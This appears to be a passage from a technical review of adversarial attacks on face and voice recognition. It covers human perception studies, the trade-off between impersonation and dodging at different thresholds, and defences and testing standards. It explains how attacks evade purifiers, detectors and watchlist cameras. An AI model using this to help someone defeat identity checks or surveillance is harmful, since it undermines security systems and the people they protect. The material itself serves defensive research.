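No one seems to have published a count of how many papers that claim imperceptibility tested it on people. The survey of 32 papers counted the use of norms instead. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed work on attacks with no norm budget. They give examples, not a complete count, naming three papers that didn't evaluate image quality, six that relied only on automatic measures and seven that used human raters. They consider even the studies with raters inadequate, because those studies typically left out safeguards such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants they needed.

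Their own study had 346 participants, who looked at real and altered photographs from ImageNet. Before starting, participants had to pass a colour-blindness test, since someone who can't see a colour change would make an attack look better than it is. The study counts an attack as imperceptible if

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R(x)]\big|\le\Delta$$

where $R$ is a person's rating of how modified a picture looks, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and the tolerance $\Delta$ is 0.2. Despite the word "imperceptible", this is closer to a test of whether changes go unnoticed, because it compares ratings of altered pictures with ratings of real ones and doesn't require anyone to tell a particular pair apart.

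All six attacks failed. Three changed colours and three used image-generating models, and both kinds of change are supposed to look natural. An attack could also pass even if people could easily spot some of its pictures. If one picture in ten looked 1.5 points more modified and the rest looked no different, the average would rise by only 0.15, and the attack would pass.

Recent tests on faces are scarcer. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes a test of attacks that stop software from swapping a face into another picture. Each participant sat at the same 27-inch screen and judged 100 images, 25 of them originals and 25 from each of three attacks. The images rotated between participants so that every group of four covered all 400. The study tested whether the changes were conspicuous and whether they harmed the picture, but not whether viewers still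 recognised the person.

To test recognition, experimenters could give people the same task as a face verifier, showing them an altered photograph beside an ordinary one of the same person and asking whether the two match. They would use both familiar faces and strangers, because people are much worse at matching strangers. For impersonation attacks, they would also pair the altered photograph with one of the victim. If viewers accepted that match more often after the alteration, the edit would be working partly as an ordinary disguise, and a border officer double-checking the machine's decision might make the same mistake.

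## Do the changes affect people who do not notice them?

Adversarial perturbations to pictures of objects and animals fool machines but have almost no effect on people. People still recognise what the pictures show, but when they must choose between two almost identical pictures, a change of two brightness steps shifts about two choices in a hundred towards the answer the attacker wanted.

### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

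*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on 38 people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment as the first of five, so the two papers are not independent evidence for that experiment's result.

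Each participant saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten frames of random high-contrast patterns that masked it. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes in so little time even on unaltered pictures, so a weak influence can show up as extra errors. If they had more time, nearly everyone would answer correctly and the influence might not show.

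The experimenters computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, to make them classify a cat as a dog, a spider as a snake, or broccoli as cabbage. They set its $L_\infty$ size, the largest change to any pixel value, at 32 brightness steps so that it would be noticeable. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture.

Participants made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up than with the control, and the 95% interval for the increase was 4 to 9 percentage points. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the right-way-up perturbation than with the control.

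### What the upside-down control rules out

Any strong noise makes a picture harder to read, so extra errors compared with clean pictures would not show that the adversarial pattern itself affects people. The flipped perturbation has the same norms, colours and mixture of coarse and fine detail, so if noise alone caused the errors, both versions should cause equally many. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

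But the control doesn't rule out that the perturbation hid something important. An attack computed for one photograph might obscure a dog's snout, while the flipped version obscures only grass. Participants would then lose evidence for "dog" without gaining any for "cat". Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the effect. When 50 other people did the cat-or-dog task without a time limit, they got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the comparison pictures. They were still right most of the time, but the difference qualifies the earlier paper's statement that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled.

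Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem in another part of the experiment. They showed participants pictures of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered by 40 steps towards either "cat" or "dog", and participants still had to choose one of those two answers. Hiding part of an aeroplane shouldn't favour either answer, but participants chose the attacker's target more than half the time. The same happened with the other two pairs of categories. The perturbation therefore seems to add something that people associate with the target. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

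### Two nearly identical pictures

Most attacks on faces use changes smaller than 32 steps. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given object or animal, such as a cat.

| Experiment | The two versions | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% (95% interval) |
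|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat altered to look more cat-like to networks, and the same cat altered to look less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each design has a weakness that another makes up for. In Experiment 2, the perturbation might make one cat look more like a cat simply by sharpening it and blurring the other. Experiment 3 matches the two perturbations in size, but one may still be easier to see. In a separate test, the attacked pictures looked more distorted than the mirrored controls, although distortion didn't explain people's choices.

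In Experiment 4, participants answered two questions about the same pair of pictures, which deals with both problems: which looks more like a cat, and which looks more like a truck. Someone who always preferred the sharper or cleaner picture would give the same answer to both, but participants' answers changed with the question. The questions are strange, though. People had to decide, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and may have interpreted this in different ways.

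The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was already measurable at two steps. At that size, participants in Experiment 4 chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

One person gives too few answers to show a bias that small. Each participant made 96 scored choices, or 24 at each size if the experimenters divided them evenly. If a participant only guessed, the share of predicted answers in 24 choices would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Across all 389 participants, it would be about half a point, so a two-point bias is easy to detect.

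The type of network used to create the perturbation also mattered. In a fifth experiment, people compared perturbations made with vision transformers and convolutional networks for the same target. They chose the transformer version as more like the target 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with this difference. Perturbations that reshape an outline may therefore influence people more than those that look like scattered noise.

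### A preference is not a misidentification

Someone who has to say which of two omelettes looks more like a cat will pick one even if neither looks like a cat at all. A standard model of such choices shows how little it takes to produce a bias. Suppose each picture gives an impression of "cat-likeness" that varies randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the perturbations make the average impressions differ by $d$. The person picks whichever impression is stronger, so the chance of choosing the predicted picture is

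$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A result of 52% requires a $d$ of only about $0.07\sigma$.

To mistake the omelette for a cat, the person would need a stronger impression of "cat" than of "omelette". Suppose that "omelette" is normally ahead by $4\sigma$ (an invented figure), where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each impression. Chance variation would then put "cat" ahead 0.23% of the time. Adding $0.07\sigma$ to the impression of "cat" would raise this to 0.27%. The example shows how a perturbation can bias a forced choice while having almost no effect on recognition.

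Experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues support this, since people made relatively few errors when asked to classify single altered pictures, even at 16 steps. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) draws a similar distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody thinks it is one.

It is also unclear how many participants failed to notice the changes. In the main experiments, participants were asked which picture looked more like the target, not whether the two pictures differed. They could study both for as long as they liked, and changes of 8 or 16 steps are often visible. The result at two steps is better evidence that the changes can influence people who don't notice them, but it doesn't establish this. To do so, experimenters would need to ask the same people both questions and see whether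 the bias remains among those who can't tell the pictures apart.

### Patterns that anyone can see

Zhou and Firestone studied visible patterns in eight experiments, each with 200 to 400 participants. The pictures included abstract shapes that a network had labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel", coloured static, altered handwritten digits, and photographs with a noisy patch in one corner. In most experiments, participants guessed which label a machine had given the picture. When they chose between two labels for the abstract shapes, they matched the machine 74% of the time. With 48 labels, 88% of participants matched it more often than chance.

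Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that the 88% is a share of participants, not of answers. A participant who guesses at random among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures will match the machine's label once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of participants who guessed at random would count as agreeing.

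The reanalysis found that the average participant chose the machine's label for 10.1% of the pictures, compared with 2.1% expected by chance. Across this experiment and a variant of it, none of the 335 participants chose the machine's label for even half of the pictures. People can guess the machine's label more often than chance, but they usually choose a different one.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were using superficial clues. A network had confidently labelled one abstract picture "volcano", apparently because of a fluorescent orange curve. The researchers offered participants "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have the same feature. Across ten such pictures, participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. When the wrong answers were random, agreement was 49.8%. Participants seem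 to have used colour and shape to eliminate unlikely answers, without seeing the object named in the network's label.

The results for altered photographs are more relevant to printed glasses and patches. In the reanalysis, when the photograph had a visible patch, people picked the machine's label over a random one 73.5% of the time. This isn't very surprising, because the patches sometimes looked like small versions of the target.

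Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could do the same with faint perturbations spread over a whole picture. They note that the eye may fail to register these, in which case the result would provide little evidence about how the brain recognises objects. For visible perturbations, they conjecture that attacks that transfer between accurate models will tend to produce pictures that people think resemble the target.

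If that holds for faces, a patch that makes many systems accept Ana as Ben should look at least slightly like Ben. Dujmović and colleagues tested a related idea with 20 abstract pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives shared visible features with the picture. The pictures resembled their targets only loosely.

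Visible changes can alter what people see in a photograph. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) computed perturbations on adversarially trained networks. At an $L_2$ budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Perturbations from ordinary networks had very little effect on people. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture with values from 0 to 1, a norm of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 brightness steps, so this result doesn't concern faint noise.

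### Face-selective neurons in monkeys

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) altered photographs of people to look like monkeys. They showed the pictures to two macaques while recording from neurons that respond selectively to faces. They then used a classifier trained on these recordings to judge whether the neurons had responded as they would to a human face or a monkey face. In a separate test, people labelled the same pictures "human" or "monkey", with ample time to look.

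The experimenters made some of the perturbations with an ordinary attack on 14 networks. They made others using a network fitted to the responses of 22 neurons in one monkey, which served as a rough model of the visual system they were trying to fool. The root-mean-square change ranged from about 14 to 28 brightness steps.

The ordinary attack barely affected the neurons or the people. With the largest changes, the best method based on neurons made people answer "monkey" for 64% of the altered human faces, while the classifier labeled the neurons' responses as monkey-like for only 19%. Changing half of people's answers took a root-mean-square change of about 27 steps, compared with about 1.4 for the networks. The experimenters caution that the true gap is probably smaller, because they could search for weaknesses much more thoroughly in the networks than in people.

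These results are compatible with the small biases in the side-by-side tests. Yuan and colleagues asked people to label one picture at a time, so a slight resemblance to a monkey would rarely change the answer.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested much smaller changes. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Over six days, they repeatedly updated a model of the sites' responses and used it to compute stronger perturbations.

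The sites responded to perturbations with an $L_2$ norm of 1, equivalent to changing every value by about two thirds of a brightness step. People were briefly shown two pictures in succession and judged whether they were identical. For perturbations of this size, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a norm of about 2.5, a perturbed picture from a category that normally produced a weak response at a site could produce as strong a response as a picture from the site's preferred category.

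Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a change people miss can affect a visual system. But the neurons were a monkey's, and each perturbation targeted a single site, whereas recognition depends on many neurons together. Guo and colleagues don't know whether such a change would alter what the animal recognises, or whether the brain corrects the error later.

### Would people see or hear someone else?

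None of these studies tests whether a perturbation changes whom people recognise, and none uses voices. Yuan and colleagues used faces, but asked participants only whether each was human or monkey. A face model may also rely on different patterns from an object classifier, so the 52% result may not apply to a photograph of Ana that a machine accepts as Ben.

Experiment 4 could be adapted to test this. Experimenters would alter one copy of a photograph of Ana towards Ben and another towards Chloe, then ask people which copy looks more like Ben and which looks more like Chloe. For dodging, they could follow Experiment 2, moving one copy towards Ana's template and the other away from it. Listeners could compare altered recordings in the same way, though they would have to hear the recordings one after the other and rely on memory.

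Even a clear bias in such a test might not affect an officer's decision at a passport desk. People in the test choose which of two versions of a photograph looks slightly more like someone else, while the officer sees one photograph and decides whether it shows the traveller.

Elsayed and colleagues also warn that someone could alter a photograph of a politician to make them seem more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues add that an effect too weak to matter for one viewer could matter across a large population. Neither group tested judgements of trustworthiness. The effect on voters also cannot be estimated from a two-point bias between two versions of a picture, because voters would normally see only one version and know other things about the politician.

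## How do thresholds and defences affect the two kinds of attack?

Raising a verifier's threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. In two sets of tests on faces, some technical defences similarly stopped many impersonations but did little against dodging, and some of them may even have helped dodgers.

### The threshold trade-off

Under the angle rule, an impersonator has to rotate her embedding by $\varphi-\alpha$ and a dodger by $\alpha$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two people's templates and $\alpha$ is the threshold angle. The two rotations add up to $\varphi$, so every degree that a stricter threshold adds to the impersonator's rotation is subtracted from the dodger's. The table assumes templates 90° apart. Its last column is for a dodger whose ordinary photograph scores 0.80 against her own template, so her embedding is already 36.9° from that template.

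| Threshold | Impersonation | Dodging from a perfect match | Dodging from an ordinary photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 23.6° | 66.4° | 29.6° |
| 0.50 | 30.0° | 60.0° | 23.1° |
| 0.60 | 36.9° | 53.1° | 16.3° |
| 0.70 | 44.4° | 45.6° | 8.7° |
| 0.80 | 53.1° | 36.9° | 0° |

Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.70 nearly doubles the rotation an impersonator needs and cuts the rotation a dodger with an ordinary photograph needs by about 70%. At 0.80 the system rejects that photograph even without an attack, so the extra security also means rejecting honest users. The pixel changes needed won't scale exactly with these angles, but they should still increase for the impersonator and decrease for the dodger.

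A strict threshold makes sense for a door, a phone or a bank account, because a false acceptance lets an intruder in, while someone who avoids being recognised usually only locks herself out.

Watchlist operators have the opposite priority, because a wanted person benefits from a missed match. But loosening the threshold quickly increases false alarms. Suppose 50,000 people who aren't on a list of 1,000 names walk past a camera in a day. With a false match rate of one in a million, about 50 of them set off an alarm. At one in 10,000, about 4,760 do. Staff who face thousands of false alarms may stop taking them seriously, which would also help the dodger.

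Some organisations face both kinds of attack at once. A licensing office checks that an applicant matches the identity he claims, and may also search for his face under other names. It can use a strict threshold for the check, such as 0.70, and a loose one for the search, such as 0.40. If the two people's templates are at a right angle, an applicant needs 44.4° of rotation to pass as the victim, and 66.4° to escape the search as well. Using two thresholds avoids the trade-off of a single one, but the search returns more false matches, which staff then have to check.

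### A defence that stopped impersonation but not dodging

Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), tested printed eyeglasses on systems that photograph a face in near-infrared light and return the most similar person from a gallery of ordinary photographs. For each of six models, three wearers each tried to dodge recognition and to impersonate one randomly chosen target. The experimenters took ten photographs of each attempt. The attackers had full access to the models.

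Dodging succeeded in 98.33% of photographs and impersonation in 77.77%, averaged over the six models. On the one defended model, the rates were 96.66% and 36.66%. Because the averages include that model, it is fairer to compare it with LightCNN-DVG, the undefended model from which the experimenters made it.

| Test | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 99.80% | 99.56% |
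| Dodging with digital glasses | 100% | 100% |
| Impersonation with digital glasses | 91.01% | 52.66% |
| Dodging with printed glasses | 30 of 30 photographs | 29 of 30 |
| Impersonation with printed glasses | 29 of 30 photographs | 11 of 30 |

The printed result for impersonation is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten of the 11 successes on the defended model came from one wearer, who succeeded in all ten photographs, while the second wearer had none and the third had one. The random targets also differed between models, and on one undefended model a wearer failed in all ten photographs. The digital tests used far more photographs and targets and show the same pattern, so the defence probably did hinder impersonation.

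The defence also weakened dodging, but not enough to change the result. In the digital tests, a successful dodger's similarity to the wrong person exceeded her similarity to herself by an average of 0.50 on the undefended model and 0.36 on the defended one. For impersonation, the target's average lead over the attacker fell from 0.34 to 0.09. A dodger can choose whichever of several hundred people is easiest to reach, so the lead was larger to begin with.

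The cost in accuracy sounds small, but the error rate on ordinary photographs more than doubled, from 0.20% to 0.44%.

### Adversarial training

The defended model had gone through adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Training normally looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause within a budget:

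$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+r,y;\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the gradient search an attacker would run, so each training step includes several attack steps and takes longer. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights. A model trained to resist attacks may stop using faint patterns that help with ordinary photographs, which is one explanation for the loss of accuracy.

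The model learns to resist the attacks it is trained on. In the infrared study, these were rectangular patches of computed noise, which the developers hoped would also prepare the model for glasses. Kilany and Mahfouz note that models defended in this way are still vulnerable to attacks that work differently.

The same patch-based training did much worse on face verification. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built three-dimensional computer models of faces and attacked an ArcFace network with visible patches covering 8% of the picture. After adversarial training, the four standard white-box attacks still succeeded at impersonation 90% to 97% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell from 88.86% to 79.55%.

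The decision rule may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In the infrared test, an impersonator's image had to match the victim better than it matched anyone else in the gallery, including the impersonator herself. In the verification test, it only had to pass a threshold, which was a cosine of just 0.19 in the examples Yang, Wu and colleagues show. That threshold accepts anything within 79° of the victim's template.

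### Cleaning the input

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the recognition model, which stays unchanged. The simplest version compresses the picture as a JPEG file, which discards some fine detail. Other versions smooth areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. A second network can counter patches by locating the suspicious area and erasing it.

Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish methods that clean every input from those that clean only the inputs a detector has flagged. The second kind leaves genuine photographs unaltered, while cleaning them might cause the system to reject them.

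The table gives results from the 2025 verification test. "Standard" gives the range of results across four white-box attacks, and "adapted" gives the result for the most successful attack that took the defence into account. SAC and PatchZero both locate and remove patches, and the versions tested here were trained on adversarial patches.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Impersonation: standard | Impersonation: adapted | Dodging: standard | Dodging: adapted |
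|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.86% | 89–100% | 100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 89.98% | 93–100% | 100% | 88–99% | 100% |
| SAC | 80.55% | 3–22% | 52% | 79–86% | 86% |
| PatchZero | 85.85% | 3–27% | 99% | 6–20% | 98% |
| Adversarial training | 79.55% | 90–97% | 97% | 67–96% | 96% |
| Moving camera | 89.03% | 1–7% | 7% | 1–14% | 14% |

SAC shows the bias towards one goal most clearly, stopping at least 78% of standard impersonations but no more than 21% of dodges. Erasing a patch removes the pattern that made the network mistake Ana for Ben. It may also remove part of Ana's face, but that doesn't hurt her if she is trying to avoid recognition. This can't be the whole explanation, because PatchZero also removes patches and did well against standard dodging.

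Both purifiers looked worse when the attacker computed the patch on a different network. Without a defence, patches made on two other networks impersonated the target 28% and 23% of the time, and dodged 44% and 35% of the time. With PatchZero, impersonation fell to 8% and 5%, but dodging rose to 51% and 48%. With SAC, impersonation fell to 11% and 12%, and dodging rose to 47% and 44%. The increases in dodging could be chance, because the rates come from at most 100 pairs of faces. Still, the defences removed more than half of the successful impersonations in most cases, and there was no sign that they reduced dodging.

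The patches in this test were easy to see. A faint perturbation spread over a whole face has no edge for a purifier to find and no single area to erase, so the results for SAC and PatchZero are weak evidence of how they would handle invisible changes.

### Why the attacker has to know about the defence

PatchZero appeared to stop nearly three quarters or more of impersonation attempts, but an attack designed to account for it succeeded 99% of the time. A defence can easily look strong because it disrupts the attacker's search for adversarial examples, without making the model itself any safer.

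A purifier might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16, so that values of 100 and 101 both become 96. Tiny changes to the input then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary search has no direction to follow. The experimenter records a failed attack, but larger changes still get through the rounding, so adversarial examples may be as common as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged, then check the result on the real system. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation, was one of the adapted attacks in the 2025 test.

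Lan and colleagues make the same distinction for voices. They say a feasible defence must at least resist an attacker who knows nothing about it. If a company keeps its defence secret, its security depends partly on nobody finding out how the defence works.

The best defence in the table moves the camera to take up to 16 views of the face, combining the views so far and choosing the next angle to reduce its uncertainty. Moving the camera at random held three of the standard attacks to between 4% and 8% impersonation success, but the fourth, which had computed its patch to work from many angles, still succeeded 77% of the time.

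The choice of views and the way the system combines them therefore seem to matter. Yang, Wu and colleagues attacked the whole process as well as its individual parts, which makes their result more convincing than a test with standard attacks alone. However, they designed both the defence and the attacks on it, and tested them only in simulation. At a passport gate with a fixed camera, the traveller would have to turn her head, and a system that receives a single uploaded photograph couldn't use this defence.

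### Detecting altered inputs

A detector is a second classifier that decides whether an input is genuine or adversarial. It can leave the recognition model unchanged, so its main drawback is that it flags some genuine inputs.

A detector can flag many genuine inputs for each attack it catches, because attacks are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 submissions is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine inputs. In a million submissions, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 genuine inputs, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged submissions is an attack.

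What the system does with a flagged input matters as much as the detection rate. At a locked door, the system can refuse entry, which stops an impersonator. If a surveillance system discards the flagged image, however, the dodger succeeds, because the system never compares her with the watchlist. To stop dodging, the system has to respond to a flag by alerting a member of staff or at least taking another photograph.

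Detectors also need testing against attackers who can inspect them. Such an attacker can add the detector's score to her objective and search for a perturbation that fools both the detector and the recognition model.

### Certified bounds

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, since another attempt might succeed. A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the decision.

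Randomised smoothing gives such a guarantee for a system that chooses from a list. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the most common answer. If Ana's name comes up with probability $p_A$ above one half, no perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can stop the smoothed system from returning it. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 37,632 values of an aligned colour face, that is about three quarters of a brightness step each. A perturbation that uses a full $L_\infty$ budget of 8 steps has a norm of about 6.1, more than ten times as large.

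The guarantee for a particular impersonation can be wider. If Ben's name comes up with probability $p_B$, he can't overtake Ana within

$$R_B=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

For $p_B=0.001$ this is 0.68. The system estimates these probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so it has to use cautious values, and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. It also has to run the network many times for each decision. More noise widens the radius but usually lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognise faces through the noise. A standard deviation of 0.25 is already about 64 brightness steps.

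For a verifier, a bound could instead limit how far a perturbation of a given size rotates the embedding. Suppose a designer can prove that the rotation is at most 10° per unit of the perturbation's $L_2$ norm. Ana's ordinary photograph is 36.9° from her own template and 90° from Ben's. At a threshold of 0.40, it would be safe from dodging up to a norm of 3.0 and from impersonating Ben up to 2.4. At 0.70, the two limits would be 0.9 and 4.4. Raising the threshold therefore weakens the guarantee against dodging and strengthens the one against impersonation, the same trade-off as with the angles.

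### What a human reviewer can catch

Having a reviewer look for signs of tampering adds little when the perturbation is invisible, because the reviewer sees a normal photograph of Ana.

Comparing faces is more useful. If the system has accepted Ana's photograph as Ben's, a reviewer who sees it next to Ben's stored picture may notice that they show two people. The change is too faint to disguise Ana, which helps the reviewer. But people are poor at matching strangers' faces, and an attacker may be able to choose a victim who resembles her, which would probably also reduce the perturbation she needs.

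A reviewer is much less likely to catch a dodger, because staff at a watchlist camera see the alarms and a successful dodge doesn't raise one.

Some services also send the wrong cases to their reviewers. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft from the International Organization for Standardization, describes several ways to check identity remotely. In one, a person looks at the transaction only if the automatic score is low, so a reviewer never sees an impersonator whose perturbation produces a high score. In another, a person checks every transaction within 72 hours, so someone at least has the chance to compare the faces.

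Visible objects are easier for people to deal with, because a guard can ask someone to take off their glasses without knowing whether the glasses are adversarial. Cohen and Sharif suggest that human supervisors could make sure nobody wears accessories on their face, which operators could start doing immediately, though at some expense.

### Altered files and worn objects

An attacker can reach the recognition model through the sensor, for example by wearing printed glasses in front of a camera or playing a recording to a microphone through a loudspeaker. She can also bypass the sensor by replacing the data after capture, for example with software that emulates a webcam.

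Submitting a file directly to the system suits faint perturbations, because this avoids the errors that printing and photographing add. Lan and colleagues accordingly rank directly submitted files as the hardest voice attacks to defend against.

The route also depends on the attacker's goal. If she is opening a bank account from her own phone, she controls the device and can try to tamper with the video it sends. An attacker walking past a street camera has to wear her perturbation because she doesn't control the camera.

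Testing standards follow the same division. According to *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), ISO/IEC 30107 covers attacks at the sensor, while the European specification CEN/TS 18099 and the planned ISO/IEC 25456, both of which Carta edits, cover attacks that replace the data just after the sensor. None of the three covers attacks at later stages, such as changing the score or the stored template.

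Liveness detection belongs to the first group. It checks whether a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph, a screen or a mask. Adversarial glasses fit the broad definition of a presentation attack, which is anything presented to the sensor to interfere with the system. But the wearer is alive and her face is real, so a check that looks only for those things should not reject her.

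### Do injection tests cover adversarial perturbations?

In July 2026, CEN/TS 18099 was the only formal specification in operation for injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the ISO standard based on it should follow in 2027.

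The ISO draft's definitions are wide enough to include adversarial perturbations, because they cover any sample that an attacker has altered to impersonate a victim or to hide the original characteristics (dodging). However, the draft's examples are replayed recordings, edited and morphed images, deepfakes and synthetic faces or voices, with no mention of adversarial perturbations. It describes the typical attacker as an impostor who wants the system to recognise him as a specific person.

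The laboratory chooses which attacks to try, so a product could pass without being tested against an adversarial perturbation. The middle of the draft's three levels requires at least ten kinds of altered or artificial sample and two ways of injecting them, with 25 person-days for the whole evaluation. The highest level requires 15 kinds and three ways, over at least 30 days.

If a laboratory did try an adversarial example, the result would depend on how the draft rates the attack. An attack counts once it has got past the system and the evaluator has repeated it. The evaluator then sets the attack's level by adding up points for the effort of developing and repeating it. The product fails if that level is no higher than the level of the evaluation. Suppose a perturbation takes an expert more than 25 days to develop, but anyone can then repeat it within an hour using the expert's software.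 This would earn 15 points, in the "basic" band of 10 to 19, before the evaluator adds points for the other criteria. An attack that reached 40 points would count as "high", and a product that it defeated could still pass at the middle level.

The draft also limits how far a developer can improve security by rejecting legitimate users. The laboratory has to run at least 300 legitimate transactions, and the draft recommends that the system reject no more than 15% of them. This limit is loose, since a product could reject 45 of 300 legitimate transactions and still meet it.

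Some of the required protections would work against adversarial files even if no test includes such files. The draft calls for measures against virtual cameras and for cryptographic protection of the data on its way from the capture device. If these work, they keep out an altered file in both kinds of attack, whatever its pixels contain. Checks on the sample itself are less likely to help, because they look for flaws such as blur around the mouth or abrupt cuts in a voice, which a faint perturbation need not cause. Random instructions, such as turning the head left and then right, would be a greater obstacle, because a perturbation computed in advance for one photograph may not work on a moving face.

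None of this protects a service that invites people to upload a photograph. The draft defines an injection attack as replacing the sample that the capture device took. An applicant who alters her own picture before uploading it hasn't replaced anything, so the system would receive the file through its normal upload process.
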